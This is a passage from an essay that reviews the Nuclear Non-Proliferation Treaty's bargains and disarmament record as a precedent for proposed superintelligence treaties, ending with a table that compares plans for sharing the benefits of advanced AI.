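The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so, the last of them China, which carried out its first test in October 1964. India first tested a device in 1974. It could join only as a country without nuclear weapons, so it would have to disarm first, and it has never signed. The members have never amended the treaty, so the 1967 date still determines which countries count as nuclear-weapon states under it.

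The other members received two promises in return for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. In Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

The nuclear powers largely kept the first promise. About thirty countries produce nuclear electricity, and most of them have never had nuclear weapons. But after India's test, the countries that export nuclear technology began to restrict the equipment for making reactor fuel, because it can also make material for bombs. In 2008 they exempted India from their general ban on nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full inspections. This gave India much of the benefit of the treaty without requiring it to join or disarm,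 which probably displeased countries that had done both.

The record on disarmament is much worse. The world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and it has roughly 12,000 now. The reduction since the peak owes more to the end of the Cold War and to agreements between Washington and Moscow than to the NPT, and none of the treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states has given up its weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In 2017 many countries without nuclear weapons negotiated a treaty to ban them, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

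The two promises probably differ because selling reactors earned the nuclear powers money and left their lead intact, whereas disarmament would have ended it. Article VI also has no deadline, and the treaty requires inspections only for countries without nuclear weapons. After 25 years, the treaty's members had to decide whether to renew it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and so lost their best opportunity to demand faster disarmament.

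Still, the NPT seems to have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody can say how many countries would have built them without it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the treaty with keeping the number down, although India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea withdrew.

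A nuclear weapons treaty can still be useful with four exceptions, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so their draft treaty is much harder to leave than the NPT. It also improves on the NPT by restricting and inspecting the leading countries. However, a surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Other countries would then have to rely on routine monitoring, whistleblowers and their own spies, of which smaller countries have fewer.

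The NPT is a worse precedent for a country asked to stand aside while others build superintelligence. India could catch up after 1967 because the nuclear powers' lead did not enable them to stop it. A superintelligence might enable its owners to stop others from catching up. A promise to share later would then be much like Article VI, with even less pressure on the leaders to keep it.

### The plans compared

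| Plan | What people share | With whom | When | What holds the leader to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised ascension | The ascent itself | Members of the team | At the moment of uploading | A security system during the ascent, then mutual deterrence |
| Paced development | A slower pace, though leaders may keep their lead | Competing developers | Before superintelligence | Outside evaluators, rivals' reactions and any law that governments pass |
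| Income sharing | Profits or shares | One country's citizens, or everyone | After large profits, or earlier if people receive shares | Contracts, taxes and courts |
| Guaranteed access and compute allotments | Use of AI | Citizens or everyone | Once a developer releases a system | Law or goodwill, unless the weights are public |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Use of AI and help in using it | Member countries | Once it has bought or built a system | Contracts, with no hold over developers outside it |
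| Intelsat for AGI | Votes, profits and restricted use | Mainly founders and investors, with a tenth of the shares for all countries in good standing | From its founding, with new terms within five years of AGI | Shutdown switches, divided weights and chip suppliers |
| Open global investment | Shares and shareholders' votes | Anyone who can pay | Immediately | Company law and the home government |
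| Halt treaty | Restraint, and use of permitted AI | All member countries | Until the United States and China agree to end it | Inspections, control of chips and the threat of sabotage or attack |
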